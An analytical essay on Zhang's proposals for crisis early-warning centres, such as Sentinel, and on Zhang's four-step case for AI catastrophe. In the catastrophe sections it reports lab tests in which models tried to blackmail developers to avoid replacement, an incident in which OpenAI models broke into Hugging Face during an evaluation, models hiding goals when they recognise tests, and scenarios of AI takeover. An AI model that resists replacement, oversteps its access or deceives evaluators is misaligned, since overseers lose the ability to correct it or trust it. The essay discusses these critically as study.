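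In the same post, Zhang suggested publicising skilled forecasters' estimates of existential risk to attract students and policymakers, as long as the estimates were "not-crazy (by longtermist EA lights)". Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. That condition is a mistake if the aim is to inform people, because estimates that appear only when the publisher likes them are poor evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' low figures along with the experts' higher ones.

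### What an alert would mean

When a crisis is rare, most alerts are false even if the warning system is good. Suppose a crisis has a 0.1% chance of starting in any given month, and a warning centre raises an alert in 90% of the months when one starts and in 2% of the months when none does. Over 1,000 months, the centre can expect one crisis, 0.9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so an alert means about a 4% chance of a crisis.

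That is still 43 times the normal risk, enough to justify any precaution that costs less than about 1/23 of what it would save in a real crisis. Checking the news more closely or calling a few experts would easily qualify, but shutting down a city might not.

Zhang's hot teams could check the signal teams' findings. If this second check were independent and had the same error rates as the first, an alert that passed both would mean about a 67% chance of a crisis, though the centre would catch only 81% of crises. In practice, both teams would read many of the same reports, so the improvement would be smaller.

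It would also be hard to tell whether the centre worked. It would raise an alert about once every four years and have an 89% chance of going ten years without a crisis. Staff could practise on smaller outbreaks, but they would rarely learn how well they handle the events that matter most. Zhang had seen the same kind of feedback problem in Metaculus's extinction questions, and shorter horizons only partly solve it.

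### Whether a warning leads to action

A commenter on Zhang's proposal objected that it said a lot about how to improve short-range forecasting but offered little evidence that doing so would be useful. The commenter wanted more examples of questions worth forecasting and of actions that extra notice would make possible, along with an estimate of what those actions were worth. Another reader was happy to see one case examined in depth but agreed that the whole argument depended on a single hypothetical use. The first commenter replied that the case was worth examining, but that Zhang had asserted its value without justifying it. Zhang accepted that the title was misleading and changed it.

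The objection is largely right, since Zhang's own examples suggest that knowing about a crisis early is often not enough. Some effective altruists took COVID-19 seriously before most people did and bought masks and food, but did little to limit the pandemic early on. Some also saw the Russian invasion of Ukraine coming, yet nobody planned the evacuation of fellow effective altruists there until the war had begun. In a smaller case of the same problem, Zhang paid a forecasting consultancy, Sage, to write questions about the main uncertainties in the post's proposal, but later admitted to never getting around to reviewing them.

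Two related projects tried to connect warnings with action. In April 2022, Kulveit and Leech's *Case for emergency response teams* proposed ALERT, a reserve of 30 to 50 people who could switch to emergency work at two days' notice. It would keep a legal organisation and some money ready, hold yearly exercises and have someone watch for a clear trigger. The project raised seed funding, formed a board and found 50 candidate reservists, but it never became operational.

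Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived the idea in a smaller and cheaper form, which became Sentinel. He and a colleague had predicted the invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, but they were disappointed that they could not help more people get out. Sentinel set up one team to forecast and another to respond. When Iran struck Israel, the forecasters had warning a week ahead and again the day before, and Sentinel convened part of its response team, which learned how to assemble faster but took no action.

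By late 2025, Sentinel had about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and five part-time forecasters. It had put less effort into emergency response that year because it lacked money. It reported a Brier score of 0.1777. Brier scores measure the squared error of forecasts, and on the usual scale a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Sentinel warned that it had no clear benchmark for its score because it had not accounted for question difficulty. It also estimated that, fully funded, it would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. Zhang's commenter had wanted this kind of estimate, although Sentinel was estimating its own impact and said the figure might be too optimistic.

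Sentinel was still publishing weekly forecasts in April 2026, when Sempere (2026) estimated in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause over $15 billion in damage within a year. Its founders have recommended Zhang's proposal as further reading, but Sentinel is far smaller than the centre Zhang imagined and publishes its forecasts openly. Sentinel has shown that a few people can keep up regular monitoring on a modest budget, but not yet that their warnings can change the outcome of a major crisis.

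AI has probably made Zhang's staffing estimate too high. Sentinel uses software to scan millions of news items, and its forecasters have agreed to help build tools that capture their skills, so that they can spend more time deciding what the tools should watch. In 2024 the best human forecasters were more accurate than language models, but that comparison is too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026. Even somewhat less accurate models could do much of the reading and routine updating that Zhang assigned to the cold and signal teams, so a centre might now need fewer than 50 people. Some of them would still have to choose the questions, set the threshold and persuade others to act. AI forecasters also get little feedback on rare crises, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so having one copy check another would be less useful than an independent check. When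 warning about AI, the centre would also be relying on the kind of system it was watching.

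## The case for AI catastrophe and what would count against it

In February 2026 Zhang published *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026), a newsletter essay of about 2,500 words for people new to the subject. Zhang explained on the EA Forum (Linch, 2026) that another introduction seemed necessary because the existing ones tended to be too complicated, sound like science fiction or rely on insiders' jargon. Zhang admitted that the new essay had some of these faults too. It also sounds more certain than Zhang usually does, because Zhang left out many of the usual qualifications to make it more enjoyable to read.

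### The four steps and the evidence for them

Zhang first claims that the world's largest technology companies are building AI that will outperform people at almost every task of economic or military importance. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have said they are aiming for human-level or superhuman AI, and their companies are spending billions of dollars on it. Zhang thinks they will probably succeed unless someone stops them. In February, Zhang judged that AI was already better than the best humans at a few things, such as Go and weather forecasting. In the same assessment, it was about as good as skilled professionals at coding and competition mathematics, and slightly worse than people at most tasks, especially physical ones.

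Zhang expects rapid progress to continue, partly because most past forecasts were too slow. In 1997 experts thought superhuman Go was a century away, but it took about two decades. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to write simple Python functions by 2027. A reader questioned this example because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could already write them in October 2021. Zhang replied by linking to a chart in a write-up of the survey. If the reader is right about Copilot, either many researchers didn't know what AI could already do, or they took the question to mean something harder. Either way, the example is weak evidence of how well they predict progress. Zhang also gives no examples of forecasts that were too fast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence, since its organisers fixed the questions in advance and still found that forecasters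 had underestimated AI.

The second step is that many of these AIs will pursue goals in the world instead of just answering questions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already carry out whole projects, and models have become much more goal-directed within two years. Zhang puts most weight on incentives. An AI that runs a factory is worth more than one that only gives excellent advice on running it, and an army will often prefer a drone that doesn't have to wait for a human to direct each action.

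This is a good argument that companies will build agents, but it does not establish that the agents will have lasting goals of their own. A factory owner wants an AI that does the assigned work and accepts being switched off. As evidence that AIs may not be like this, Zhang cites some laboratory tests in which models tried to blackmail developers to avoid being replaced. The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. In other writing from 2026, Zhang discussed an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Zhang called the incident clearly out of bounds and suspected that there had been other major incidents nobody yet knew about.

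In the third step, Zhang argues that nobody can specify what these AIs will want or verify what they will do. A programmer tells ordinary software exactly what to do when a user clicks a button. AI developers instead train a network on an enormous amount of text until it is very good at predicting the next word. At this stage, it might respond to a request for tax help with an insult, because people on the internet often respond that way. The developers then train it to behave like a helpful assistant in many situations.

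Zhang accepts that this second round of training removes most obvious misbehaviour in familiar situations, but expects it to work less well as models improve. They increasingly recognise tests and can hide unwanted goals. They will probably become more inclined to protect themselves and their goals, and they will face situations unlike any in their training.

The point that models may recognise tests is reasonable, but it makes Zhang's claim hard to disprove. Bad behaviour in a test supports the claim, but good behaviour may not count against it because the model could be pretending. Researchers can partly address this by comparing how models behave in tests and in ordinary use.

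The last step in the argument is that all this "can end very badly". AIs might kill or disable people to stop them from interfering or from building a rival AI. People might also die as a side effect, for example if an AI cooled the planet to run its data centres more efficiently, or if several AIs went to war. Zhang stresses that AIs could cause such harm without being conscious or hating anyone, as long as they were very capable and wanted something slightly different from what people want.

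Much of the argument depends on the word "slightly." People with different goals can usually live together, partly because trade benefits them and no one can overpower everyone else. Zhang imagines AIs so much stronger than humanity that neither reason applies. Whether a small difference in goals is dangerous therefore depends on how large the gap in power becomes and whether it grows too quickly for people to correct mistakes.

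The table separates the parts of each step that events could settle from the parts that rest mainly on reasoning.

| Step | What people can check | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform people at almost all important tasks | Whether AI matches the best people in each field, including physical work | Nothing fundamental will stop progress in the remaining fields |
| Many AIs will pursue goals | How long AI agents can work unaided, and how much authority people give them | Skill at long tasks will come with lasting goals |
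| Nobody can specify or verify those goals | Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test | Training will fail in new situations once AI is superhuman |
| This can end very badly | Smaller incidents in which AIs overstep their instructions | A much stronger agent with slightly different goals is a threat to humanity |

### How long a task AI can finish

Zhang wrote in February that AIs often had time horizons "on the order of several hours" and struggled to keep plans coherent over days. The measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

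Zhang's description was fair when it appeared. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on this measure in mid-January, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

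From 2019 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the leading model's time horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

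METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could then become anything from about 5 to 28 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

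The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The recent gains are in that range, so this irregularity does not account for them.

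Zhang's prediction that AI would get better at long tasks has held up well so far. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a 50% success rate is too low for a job like managing a factory.

### Objections from readers

One reader thought the essay should warn that catastrophe is possible even if AI does what its owners want, since a few people with obedient superhuman AI might not treat everyone else well. Giving everyone such an AI could be disastrous too. Zhang replied that most readers already distrust technology executives with that much power, and that the topic would lengthen the essay and might distract from its main message. This choice is sensible, but it leaves out one of the dangers that concern Zhang most. In another comment, Zhang was more worried about AI takeover and extreme concentration of power than about "random wanton destruction by terrorists", human or otherwise.

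Another commenter suggested a simpler story, in which someone asks an AI agent to design a deadly virus and it succeeds. The AI needs no goals of its own in this version, so someone who doubts the second and third steps could still accept it. In the same thread, Zhang conceded that another writer's short case for AI risk was in an important sense simpler, depending on what the reader already believes.

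A reader who was planning to write a refutation of AI doom praised the essay for concluding only that things "can" end badly. Zhang replied that the essay was more moderate than some introductions but more direct than others. The reader's point is important because almost anyone can accept that a catastrophe is possible, but it is harder to judge how likely one is.

### Multiplying the steps

Zhang does not put a probability on catastrophe in the essay. Readers who want one might give each step a probability and multiply the results. The figures below are illustrative and are not Zhang's.

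| Probability given to each step | All four steps hold | All eight hold, if each step is split in two |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

Small differences compound quickly. Two people who say 80% and 50% at each step may feel they only mildly disagree, yet their overall probabilities differ by a factor of nearly seven.

The calculation works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being true. Suppose someone puts 50% on AI becoming superhuman and 50% on AI pursuing goals, but thinks either both will happen or neither will. The chance of both is then 50%, but multiplying the two figures would give 25%.

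Splitting every step in two and giving each half 80%, as in the right-hand column, reduces the total from 41% to 17%, although the argument has not changed. If the four original steps each deserved 80%, the halves should get about 89% each. People who are reluctant to give such high numbers can also reach too low a total just by adding steps.

For the argument to be a forecast, its last step also has to become "this will end badly". Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance gets a 51% chance that all three hold. If they think a catastrophe is 80% likely when all three hold, the total is 41%, but if they think it is 10% likely, the total is 5%. So two people can agree about everything the companies are building and still make very different forecasts. The total covers only this route to catastrophe. Misuse of AI, or a small group using it to seize power, would add to the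 risk.

### How far apart the estimates are

Zhang is slightly more explicit about timing than about probability. In the essay, Zhang writes that AI much better than humans at almost everything will probably arrive relatively soon, though probably not in 2026, and that it is unclear whether it will take "3 years or 30". Zhang adds in a footnote that it still seems right to be "highly confused" about the date, even after thinking about the subject more than most people in the field have. Zhang thinks this uncertainty makes the matter more urgent, which is reasonable in that nobody can count on having 30 years to prepare.

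In a separate exchange on the EA Forum, Zhang told a member known for sceptical posts that the member's actual estimates of existential risk were fairly close to the forum's median. Zhang said that others, such as Vasco Grilo, gave probabilities closer to a person's lifetime risk of dying from lightning than to that of dying from heart disease. Grilo replied with an estimate of one in a million for human extinction in the next ten years, about the same as Grilo's own risk of being killed by lightning in that time. The lightning estimate assumes a one-in-a-million chance of being struck each year and a one-in-ten chance of dying if struck.

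If Grilo's rate stayed constant until 2100, the total risk would be below one in 100,000, less than a thousandth of the 1% that superforecasters gave in the Persuasion Tournament. Zhang's argument also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control, and Grilo could in principle think those outcomes are much more likely.

The sceptical member agreed with Zhang about the numbers but thought the two had a larger disagreement that the numbers didn't show. They were willing to accept some extra existential risk in return for faster progress in AI, and were largely comfortable with humans no longer being in control. They also doubted that an AI is dangerous just because its goals differ from ours. They thought the danger depends on whether people and AIs have reasons to compromise or are in a situation that pushes them into conflict.

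This is a more serious challenge to Zhang's last step than any of the comments on the essay. Zhang writes that the danger follows from "ordinary strategic logic", but the same logic often favours a deal, because fighting does damage even to the stronger side. Zhang needs to explain why a superhuman AI would gain more from removing people than from bargaining with them. The one reason given in the essay is that humans might build a rival AI. That would apply mainly to the first superhuman AIs, and only if people could not credibly promise to stop.

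### What would show the worry to be mistaken

In another 2026 discussion, Zhang considered a future in which AI became much more capable but the world stayed mostly normal. Zhang found this hard to imagine, and thought that if the worry about AI catastrophe proved wrong, it would more likely be because AI had stopped improving.

A stall would mean several years of little progress, in which robotics, persuasion and long-term autonomy stayed stuck, along with convincing evidence that AI cannot automate AI research. Zhang thought that the problem would then be mostly manageable and that some people should still work on safety, but Zhang would probably do something else.

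Evidence from late 2026 points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, a stall caused by AI's inability to help with research looks unlikely.

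Zhang gave a clearer test for the case in which AI keeps improving. Zhang would conclude that the worry was probably wrong "for some key reason" if three to five more years passed without a major catastrophe after AIs became superhumanly good at science, long-term planning and robotics, or found another route to power such as persuasion. Until then, Zhang thought people should keep working hard on the risk.

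Zhang deserves credit for naming a test that could count against the worry, but nobody can apply it yet because the test period starts only once such AIs exist. It would end between 2032 and 2034 if they arrive three years after the essay, or around 2060 if they take 30 years.

The test also implies that Zhang expects trouble to come quickly. Someone who is 80% sure the worry is right would drop below 50% after four quiet years only if they had expected at least a 29% chance of catastrophe in each year, assuming the rival view predicts none. If they had expected only 5% a year, their confidence would fall to about 77%. Zhang's test therefore doesn't suit people who expect risk to build up slowly.

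A quiet period would also be hard to interpret without knowing why nothing had gone wrong. Zhang thought the most likely explanation was that governments had slowed AI down or learned to manage its risks. In that case the four-step argument could still be correct, and people might have avoided disaster because they took it seriously. Zhang's other main explanation was that it had taken little effort to make AIs share people's intentions, which would contradict the third step.

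### Persuasion and fiction

Persuasion is an especially difficult part of the test because Zhang doubts that researchers could recognise superhuman persuasion even once it exists. For practical and ethical reasons, experiments on persuasion rarely resemble real life, and they can overstate or understate its effects. A message that changes opinions by a few percentage points in a laboratory may do nothing in an election, where even heavy advertising often has little effect. But a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate the influence of an AI that someone talks to every day.

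Zhang's example was a 2026 study by Hackenburg in which AIs beat expert human debaters in single sessions, largely by producing a large number of facts. Zhang found it implausible that a truly superhuman persuader would work that way. AI companies have also put less effort into persuasion than into coding, so Zhang thinks a sudden jump in persuasive ability shouldn't shock anyone. Zhang considers METR's graph of time horizons for software flawed but much closer to measuring something real, and sees no comparable measure for persuasion.

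These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts of persuasive AI, reassuring and alarming alike. The doubts about artificial experiments also apply to the blackmail tests Zhang uses in the essay.

Zhang was more confident about fiction. In *Tomás Bjartur*, an April 2026 essay about the science-fiction writer of that name, Zhang judged that AI fiction was still considerably worse than the best human work, but wrote that it "seems inevitable" that AI will surpass human writing, whether in one year or several. Zhang also described a nagging thought that almost all human fiction would be obsolete within "a decade tops". Zhang hoped that the deep understanding of other people that Bjartur's characters display might remain uniquely human for a few more years.

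This is among the easiest of these predictions to test, because it has a rough deadline of 2036 and does not depend on AI having goals or power. But someone would first have to decide what "obsolete" means. Readers might prefer AI stories when they don't know who wrote them and still buy books by people, so a blind comparison and sales figures could lead to opposite conclusions.
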